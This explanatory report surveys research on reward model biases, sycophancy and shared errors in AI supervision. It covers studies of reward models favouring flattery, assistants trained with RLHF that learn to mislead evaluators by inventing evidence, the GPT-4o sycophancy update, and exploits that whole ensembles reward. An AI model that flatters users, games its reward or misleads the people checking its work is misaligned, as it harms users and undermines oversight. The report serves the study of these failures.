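To test for a bias against doubt, the team began answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If an answer is wrong, the hedged version should score higher because it warns the reader. All five reward models tended to score the direct version higher. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

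The two versions differed only in their opening words, so the content of the answers can't explain the result. The test is limited by its use of a single stock phrase, since a good hedge specifies what is uncertain and why. The bias has the same direction as the one Zhou and colleagues found in preference labels, but Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models and didn't trace the bias to particular labels.

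One test for length bias used school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length and a longer version of the correct one. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer each correct version to the wrong solution equally often. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that was the longer one.

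Several of the newer models had the opposite bias. They chose the correct solution less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution higher. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of length bias by changing the reward models' internal activations, but the same approach didn't work well for the bias toward agreeing with the user.

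For the test of agreement, they kept only questions for which a reward model by itself gave the right option the highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
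| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the right-hand one. AllenAI's model did almost perfectly when the user was right, but it also switched from its correct answer to the user's wrong one more than half the time. It would have looked like the best of the five in a test where the user was always right. The DeBERTa model agreed with the user about equally often in both cases, so the user's suggestion seems to have disrupted its scoring rather than informed it.

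Reward models with shared training can still differ in the size of a bias. All three Skywork models followed wrong suggestions, but the smallest did so almost twice as often as Skywork-Qwen-8B. A model can also have the bias despite a good overall score. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time, and it followed wrong suggestions 31% of the time.

### Flattery in the Claude 2 reward model

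Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the reward model behind one of the company's assistants, Claude 2. Anthropic had trained the reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The team used the same 266 misconceptions they had shown to crowdworkers. In 95% of cases, the reward model scored a sycophantic response higher than a correction that said the user was wrong without explaining why. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

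The 95% figure probably overstates the bias towards flattery. The plain corrections gave no further details, so the reward model may have scored them lower for being unhelpful. The sycophantic responses were also selected as heavily as in the test with crowdworkers, using a reward model from the same company. The explained corrections make a fairer comparison, although that selection still favoured the sycophantic responses.

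Another test checked whether the reward model would select a truthful response when one was available. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. A selector that always chose a truthful response when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, at least one sample was truthful but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

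The reward model selected better answers when the researchers began the conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model was the same, so it must have been able to detect some of the false answers that it otherwise scored highly. It had learned from its labels about truth as well as about what raters like, and the wording of the request affected which had more influence on its scores.

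### Why optimisation can also reduce sycophancy

Stronger optimisation against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on flattery. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses per request from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to select among them. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise texts that the user liked.

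The Bradley–Terry example can explain part of this. Suppose quality (*q*) and flattery (*f*) are normally distributed among the sampled responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of *ρ*. Selecting for a high *q* + *b*·*f* raises the average flattery if *ρ* + *b* is positive and lowers it if *ρ* + *b* is negative. When a user has made a mistake, flattering responses tend to be worse, so *ρ* is negative. With *b* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.7, best-of-N reduces the average flattery, but only by about two fifths as much as it would without the bias.

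The same reward model can therefore reduce flattery about facts while increasing it where flattery barely lowers the quality of the response, as when a user wants feedback on a poem. This doesn't explain why mistakes about poets became rarer with best-of-N and more common with reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different requests and different starting models, and Sharma and colleagues left the question open.

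A fall in sycophancy during training doesn't show that the labels are unbiased. Developers could test for the bias by training against a reward model without it and seeing whether sycophancy falls further. Sharma and colleagues approximated this test by adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses with the request than without it.

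### More convincing without being more correct

An assistant can please raters without flattering them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning on human judgements makes an assistant better at its task or only better at appearing right. They trained one small model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and another to write short programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

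For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hasty evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the students' actual judgements (0.59) than the programs' correctness did (0.49).

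| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' errors after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | – |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 18.3 points more |

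The models' real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. When the reward came from judged arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learned to invent evidence or quote selectively from the passage. The programs passed the tests that evaluators tended to write, contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and were harder to read.

The evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, so they had to rely on impressions. More time would probably have helped, but crowdworkers who label responses often have no more than this.

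Before reinforcement learning, evaluators approved fewer than half of the wrong answers to the reading questions. Afterwards, they approved 65% to 70%, so most of their labels on wrong answers were incorrect. If a developer trained a new reward model on these later judgements, it would learn to score many of the wrong answers as correct. A rater's error rate therefore depends on the assistant being rated, and training the assistant raises it, so a team cannot measure it just once.

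### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a widely discussed update to GPT-4o, the language model it then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, encourage impulsive decisions and reinforce their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

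OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The sycophantic update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

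OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the new model's sycophancy. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between responses and how they used it. These users seemed to like the model. But their approval was the same kind of judgement that had gone into the new reward signal, so any taste for flattery would have raised the test results too, just as a model that learns a systematic error scores well when the test labels contain the same error. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy.

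Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts had compared the model's behaviour with their idea of how an assistant should behave, which gave them information that the ratings lacked.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change. The update also altered how the model used newer data and users' saved memories, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode fits the theory that biased labels cause sycophancy, but it can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

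### Sycophancy in assistants, 2023 to 2026

The early evidence that sycophancy was widespread came from Sharma and colleagues, who found it in the 2023 assistants Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%, while GPT-4 was affected least. These assistants are now outdated, and measurements from 2026 show large differences between models.

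*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often 17 models gave up a position they had taken, with rates from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small and much older model. More capable models tended to hold their position better, although this comparison included only 12 of the 17. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy, and the share of responses that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

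Good results on factual questions don't guarantee good results on personal ones. A study in the journal *Science* by Myra Cheng and co-authors tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When users described plainly harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

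The same study had about 2,400 people discuss or read about personal conflicts. Those who received approving responses became less willing to apologise, yet ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that people trusted and preferred the AI more when it justified their convictions. Making the tone more neutral while keeping the content made no difference, so the effect came from the approval itself. A company that asked these users for ratings would collect labels that reward approving responses.

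Some measures of sycophancy also count sympathy as a failure, though a response can acknowledge that a colleague's missed deadline was frustrating without agreeing that the colleague did it on purpose. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, scored sycophancy and sympathy separately in 500 simulated conversations, each with five messages from a user who kept pressing a point. The eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure. When told to put accuracy first, the models tended to become cold and dismissive. Developers could therefore overcorrect for sycophancy, as they seem to have done for length.

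### AI judges as supervisors

Developers increasingly have a language model, often called a *judge*, compare or score responses in place of human raters. This is cheaper and makes the labels more consistent. But a single judge applies the same bias to every label, whereas some biases partly cancel out in a group of raters with different habits.

A judge's consistency also changes how strongly its bias shows in the labels. In the Bradley–Terry example, raters chose the heavily flattering wrong answer 57% of the time. If a judge had the same bias but always picked the response it scored higher, it would choose that wrong answer every time. It would also reject the mildly flattering answer every time, so consistency improves some labels and worsens others. The remaining errors follow a perfectly consistent pattern, which makes them the easiest kind for a student model to learn.

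A judge usually works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, which can introduce a bias nobody intended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric included an instruction to avoid contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

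The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with 20 pairs of rubrics. One rubric in each pair emphasised a quality and the other its opposite. Everything else stayed the same, including the roughly 30,800 training requests. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of responses with the emphasising rubrics and in 36.93% with the opposite ones. The difference of 2.95 percentage points was small, but it was in the same direction in all 20 pairs. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

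The difference also grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and might have grown further with more training. But the researchers had searched 3,602 qualities for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 qualities at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often ordinary instructions do.

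A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own writing. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses slightly higher when they came from a model with the same origins. They tested this with ten language models by calculating how probable a response was under each model compared with the other nine. A response that is unusually probable under one model is written in something like that model's style. The scores of all five reward models correlated with this measure. The average strength was about 0.1, with values of 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in rank, so style could decide between responses of similar quality. Some correlations were negative, so a reward model may also penalise a particular style.

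The link between errors in the labels and errors in the model is closest when a model judges its own answers. In one common method, a model answers the same question several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most frequent one. Suppose it answers a sum with 12 six times and with 15 four times. If 15 is correct, the method rewards all six wrong answers and none of the right ones, making the model more likely to answer 12.

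*Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied system bias in a small model that rewarded its own answers as it learned arithmetic. The rewards became less accurate as training went on, and the errors were increasingly rewards for wrong answers. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward the same proportion of right ones. These errors were also largest when the model was confidently wrong, so its confidence didn't help to find them. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the problem, but this works only where the models make different mistakes.

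### Causes other than preference labels

The evidence so far suggests that biased preference labels can make assistants sycophantic, but it doesn't show that they are the main cause, or that two sycophantic assistants learned from similar labels. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed.

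In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied each training stage separately, using three small models whose developers had released a copy after every stage. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example responses, and developers use preference labels only after that. Two of the three models also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

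The team tested each copy for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, choosing the opinion that fits the user's self-description, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice.

| Kind of sycophancy | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
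| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

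Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and the average change over all nine was close to zero. Fine-tuning had much larger effects. It made every model more likely to match the user's opinion and protect the user's self-image, and less likely to give up a correct answer. The largest increase after fine-tuning was OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, which came after preference training, in the stage with checkable answers.

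These results are strong evidence against the view that assistants are honest until raters' labels make them dishonest. They are weaker evidence about companies that optimise heavily against a reward model, because all three developers adjusted the assistant directly to the preference labels, without a separate reward model or a long search for high scores. In the Bradley–Terry example, that search turned a weak bias into a strong one. Their training also didn't include a signal like OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

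Fine-tuning on example responses can pass on systematic label errors, because each example is a label. If the people or models that wrote the examples tended to agree with users, the fine-tuned model will learn to do the same. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. If an older assistant wrote them, they may contain a bias it learned from raters, and comparing the new model at different stages of training wouldn't reveal where the bias began.

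Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in each model that, when strengthened, made the model more sycophantic. To see which data might be responsible, they measured how strongly each training dataset activated this pattern. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from fine-tuning. They stress that this doesn't prove the datasets caused the behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two further studies from 2026 in which models became sycophantic even though their training data had been carefully filtered.

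Biased preference labels could still explain why sycophancy persists. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should have removed it from Claude 2 if the reward model had strongly penalised it. A reward model that slightly favours flattery may do little to create sycophancy but fail to remove it.

Sycophancy can also change without any training. Many assistants receive a short profile of the user with each request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed writer. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

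The models' weights were the same with and without the profile, so different labels can't explain the change. Labels may still explain why the models respond to profiles this way, and why some respond much more than others. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so real profiles may have a smaller effect. When the researchers put a long, unrelated conversation between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no added text.

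The best way to measure the effect of labels is to change only the labels. Of the studies described here, the experiment with rubrics comes closest to this. A small model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of responses, compared with an average of 39.88% under rubrics that encouraged such agreement, so the biased judges added about 2 percentage points.

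## What ensembles trained on the same labels agree on

When the members of an ensemble disagree about a response, that is a reason to distrust the response's score. The calculation with five students suggests that checking for disagreement catches mistakes peculiar to one model but not mistakes that all the models learned from the labels. Experiments with reward models support this, though some errors that whole ensembles share don't obviously come from the labels.

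### Twenty-five reward models from one set of labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same labels for each of three tasks. They first pretrained T5, a language model design from Google, five times from scratch. They changed only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and which part of a large text collection it read. They then fine-tuned each network on the labels five times, again with different seeds. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

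This made it possible to compare two kinds of ensemble. A *fine-tuning ensemble* combines five reward models that share their pretraining, while a *pretraining ensemble* combines five that were pretrained separately. A pretraining ensemble takes far more compute to build.

The reward models for summarising Reddit posts learned from labels recording which of two summaries people preferred. Those for a helpful assistant learned from preference labels for its replies. Those for summarising news articles accurately learned from labels on whether one text follows from another.

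The 25 models scored similarly on held-out labels. The largest ones matched 71.4% of the preferences about Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't. The models therefore differed in ways that their test scores didn't show, and an ensemble can use such differences.

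Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores by taking the mean, the median, the lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Some of these rules need a correction first, because the constant *c* in the Bradley–Terry formula can differ between reward models. If one model gave every response five points more than the others did, its score would never be the lowest. The team therefore added a small penalty during training that pushed the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

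The choice of rule made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any other. The table shows how often a response selected by best-of-N using the mean beat an ordinary response from the same assistant. A larger reward model trained on the same labels judged which response was better.

| Task and size of reward model | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
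|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped in every row, and separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning. With the largest models on Reddit summaries, the pretraining ensemble removed about a third of the losses that remained with a single reward model. On news summaries the gains were small, and the two kinds of ensemble hardly differed.

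Reinforcement learning optimizes harder against a reward model than best-of-N does. With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model eventually made the Reddit summaries worse. Using a pretraining ensemble reduced this decline but didn't prevent it. The judge's average score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 with the ensemble, and from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model.

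The judge in these comparisons was trained on the same labels as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the largest reward models with PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not been trained on these labels. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but it found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse. Errors shared by the first judge and the reward models could explain this difference, although PaLM 2 also differs from the first judge in other ways.

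### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded

The team then looked for habits that an assistant had picked up during reinforcement learning because the reward models scored them highly. The clearest was writing responses as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. The same happened with three of the five ensemble members when the team used each one alone.

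Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every member of the news-summary ensemble led to these changes, so no rule for combining their scores could have penalised them by much.

Raters slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and slightly preferred copying, so the reward models could learn these weak preferences from the labels, and reinforcement learning then amplified them. The labels show no such preference for lists. The reward models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies a list, such as apparent thoroughness, or they may all have mis-scored responses unlike those in their training data.

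The labels for the news summaries may even have been correct. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be false, so it is easier to keep consistent with the article. The labels recorded only consistency, so nothing in them would train a reward model to penalise a summary for leaving things out.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared habits by noting that ensemble members tend to disagree most about responses near the boundary between good and bad. The members may all extrapolate in the same direction on responses far from the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the assistant towards those responses. The members in this experiment shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of labels, any of which could have led them to extrapolate alike. The team found the habits by inspection and measured how common they became, but not how much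 each one harmed the responses.

### Estimation error and bias

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports a more optimistic result. *Overoptimisation* means that training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of the responses falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality, but asking people to judge every response is expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed earlier work and treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. This "gold" model has 7 billion parameters, and its developers had trained it on human preferences.

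The gold model scored pairs of responses, and its scores supplied the labels for much smaller reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. One version of the experiment used these labels unchanged, and another flipped 25% of them, apparently at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on identical data. They used different seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the small part that outputs the score.

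If *Rᵢ* is the score from member *i* and there are *k* members, the team's three rules are

mean: *R* = (1/*k*) Σ *Rᵢ*

worst-case: *R* = min *Rᵢ*

uncertainty-weighted: *R* = mean of *Rᵢ* − *λ* · variance of *Rᵢ*.

The worst-case rule protects against a response that some members overrate, as long as at least one member doesn't. The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a penalty from a response's score that grows with the members' disagreement about it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

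In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. To prevent overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, the first two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final responses noticeably worse.

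These gains come from reducing *estimation error*, the part of a reward model's error that varies with its seed. Using the earlier notation, suppose each member's score is

*Rᵢ* = *q* + *b*·*f* + *eᵢ*,

where *q* is the response's quality, *b*·*f* is the bias towards flattery that all members learned from the labels, and *eᵢ* is the member's own error. Averaging shrinks the *eᵢ*. The worst-case rule picks the lowest of them, and the variance depends on nothing else, because the other two terms are the same for every member. The term *b*·*f* therefore passes through all three rules unchanged.

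An invented example with five members and *λ* = 0.5 shows the difference.

| Response | Scores from the five members | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic answer that one member overrates | 0.1, −0.1, 6.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Flattering wrong answer that all overrate | 1.3, 1.4, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

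The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the correct one, while the two cautious rules rank the correct one higher. All three rules rank the flattering answer first. Disagreement is as low for that answer as for the correct one, so a larger *λ* wouldn't help.

The flipped labels don't test for a shared bias either. If the flips are random, a response that the gold model scores higher still wins 75% of its comparisons, so on average the labels still favor the better response. The team could have planted a systematic error of the same size by flipping the label only in pairs where the worse response was more flattering. All five members could then have learned the same pattern.

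The experiment also can't detect a bias in the gold model, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model overrates long answers, a small reward model that has learned to do the same is counted as correct. Coste and colleagues show that ensembles can recover a supervisor's preferences more reliably from noisy labels, but they don't test whether those preferences are right.

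### Shared errors between models from different developers

Models trained on different labels can also share errors, which suggests that labels aren't the only cause. For example, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the forecasts alone don't show which of these are responsible.

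Kim and colleagues also related shared errors to the models' known characteristics. On the leaderboard with 349 models, two models from the same company chose the same wrong option 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for other factors. A shared architecture added 7.6 points. These increases are modest compared with the average of 42%, so most of the agreement also occurs between models that share neither a company nor an architecture.

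Some of the remaining agreement may reflect undisclosed connections between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. They also point out that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although capable models may choose the same one because it is nearly right.

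The benchmark of Colombian law shows how test questions themselves can produce shared errors. Its 87% figure for agreement on the same wrong option is somewhat too high if the average includes questions that only one model missed, because a lone wrong answer counts as full agreement. Even so, the majority vote was wrong on 43 of the 305 multiple-choice questions on which at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

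All 15 models missed five further questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* suggests a reason for each. In two, the correct choice was an option such as "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose something more concrete. Another asked about a government resolution that the models hadn't received. The paper describes one question as ambiguous and attributes the failure on the last to a contested legal doctrine. Only one model matched the answer key on a sixth question, which included the option "thirty percent (10%)". All of these failures could occur without errors in the models' training labels.

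The way researchers run a test can create similar patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, which might indicate missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall ability was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the errors followed the letter rather than the question. Without one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, only a smaller effect remained.

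### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so plain agreement is a poor measure of how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*A* is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, and the measure averages this over all questions. *E* is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *n* options, then

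*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*n* − 1).

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where they happen to choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models have an observed agreement of 0.75 on questions with four options. If both give the correct option an average probability of 80%, *E* is 0.65 and κ is 0.28. If both give it 60%, *E* is 0.41 and κ is 0.57. The same agreement is much stronger evidence of shared errors when the models are less accurate.

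Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more errors, which relied on a different adjustment for accuracy.

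The correction assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so one tempting wrong option raises κ even if nothing in the models' training connects them. Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained the trend and found that harder questions increased similarity only slightly. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similar examples or labels in the later stages of training could explain this, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Replacing the usual architecture with Mamba didn't seem to make errors much more diverse.

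Similar errors matter most when one model checks another. In a test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key, because answers that repeated that model's mistakes then counted as correct.

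### Changing only the labels

Isolating the labels' contribution requires an experiment that changes only the labels. A team would choose one set of training inputs, have two supervisors label all of it, and train the same base models with the same seeds on each set of labels. It would then test every trained model on questions with carefully checked answers and, for each supervisor, list the questions on which all the models trained on that supervisor's labels gave the same wrong answer. Both sets of labels should contain about the same share of mistakes. Otherwise, differences between the two lists could come from the number of label errors as well as their pattern.

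Suppose supervisor A's students share 800 errors, and supervisor B's students share 500 of them. The other 300 disappear with B's labels, but some might have disappeared anyway. The team can estimate how many by training new students on A's labels with different seeds. If 50 of the 800 errors disappear, about 250 depend on the choice of supervisor. The 500 common errors could come from the base models or the questions, but also from mistakes that both supervisors make, so 250 is a low estimate of the labels' contribution.

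Several recent studies carry out parts of this experiment. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in up to 50% of hh-rlhf pairs, leaving the requests and responses unchanged. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, as expected with random errors. At 50% the labels carry no information, yet a reward model trained on them still ordered responses by length, which it can't have learned from the labels. The models in an ensemble could therefore all be sensitive to length because of their networks or pretraining, and a team that saw this might wrongly blame the raters.

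In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from seven base models on the same votes from a Reddit forum for legal advice. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer and had the reward models compare the two versions. An unbiased model would choose each version half the time. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B chose the version with "woman" in 90% of comparisons.

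All seven reward models reacted strongly to such statements. Across comparisons of gender, including some with no added statement, their choices differed from an even split by an average of 36 to 48 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models learned the bias from the votes, because it appeared in every architecture they tested. But these averages ignore which version each model preferred, so they are better evidence that the models were sensitive to the same thing than that they made the same error. The statements were also artificial, and the models may have been extrapolating from answers that looked quite different.

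Training on the same labels doesn't remove every difference between base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a model from each family on the same preference labels. When the two models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest.

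The same contrast appeared in the original language models, before any preference training. The team also trained its own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The difference persisted with two separate sets of preference labels, although more labels reduced it. An ensemble that mixes families may therefore keep some diversity that changing the seed wouldn't provide. But neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a mistake, so the result doesn't show that such an ensemble would disagree about an error in its labels.

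*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) connected biases more directly to the training data. It examined four reward models trained on the same preferences and found that several features were more common in either the chosen or the rejected responses. The models often relied on such features more heavily than people did. This is consistent with the models learning biases from the labels and exaggerating them, but the study didn't compare these models with matching ones trained on other labels.

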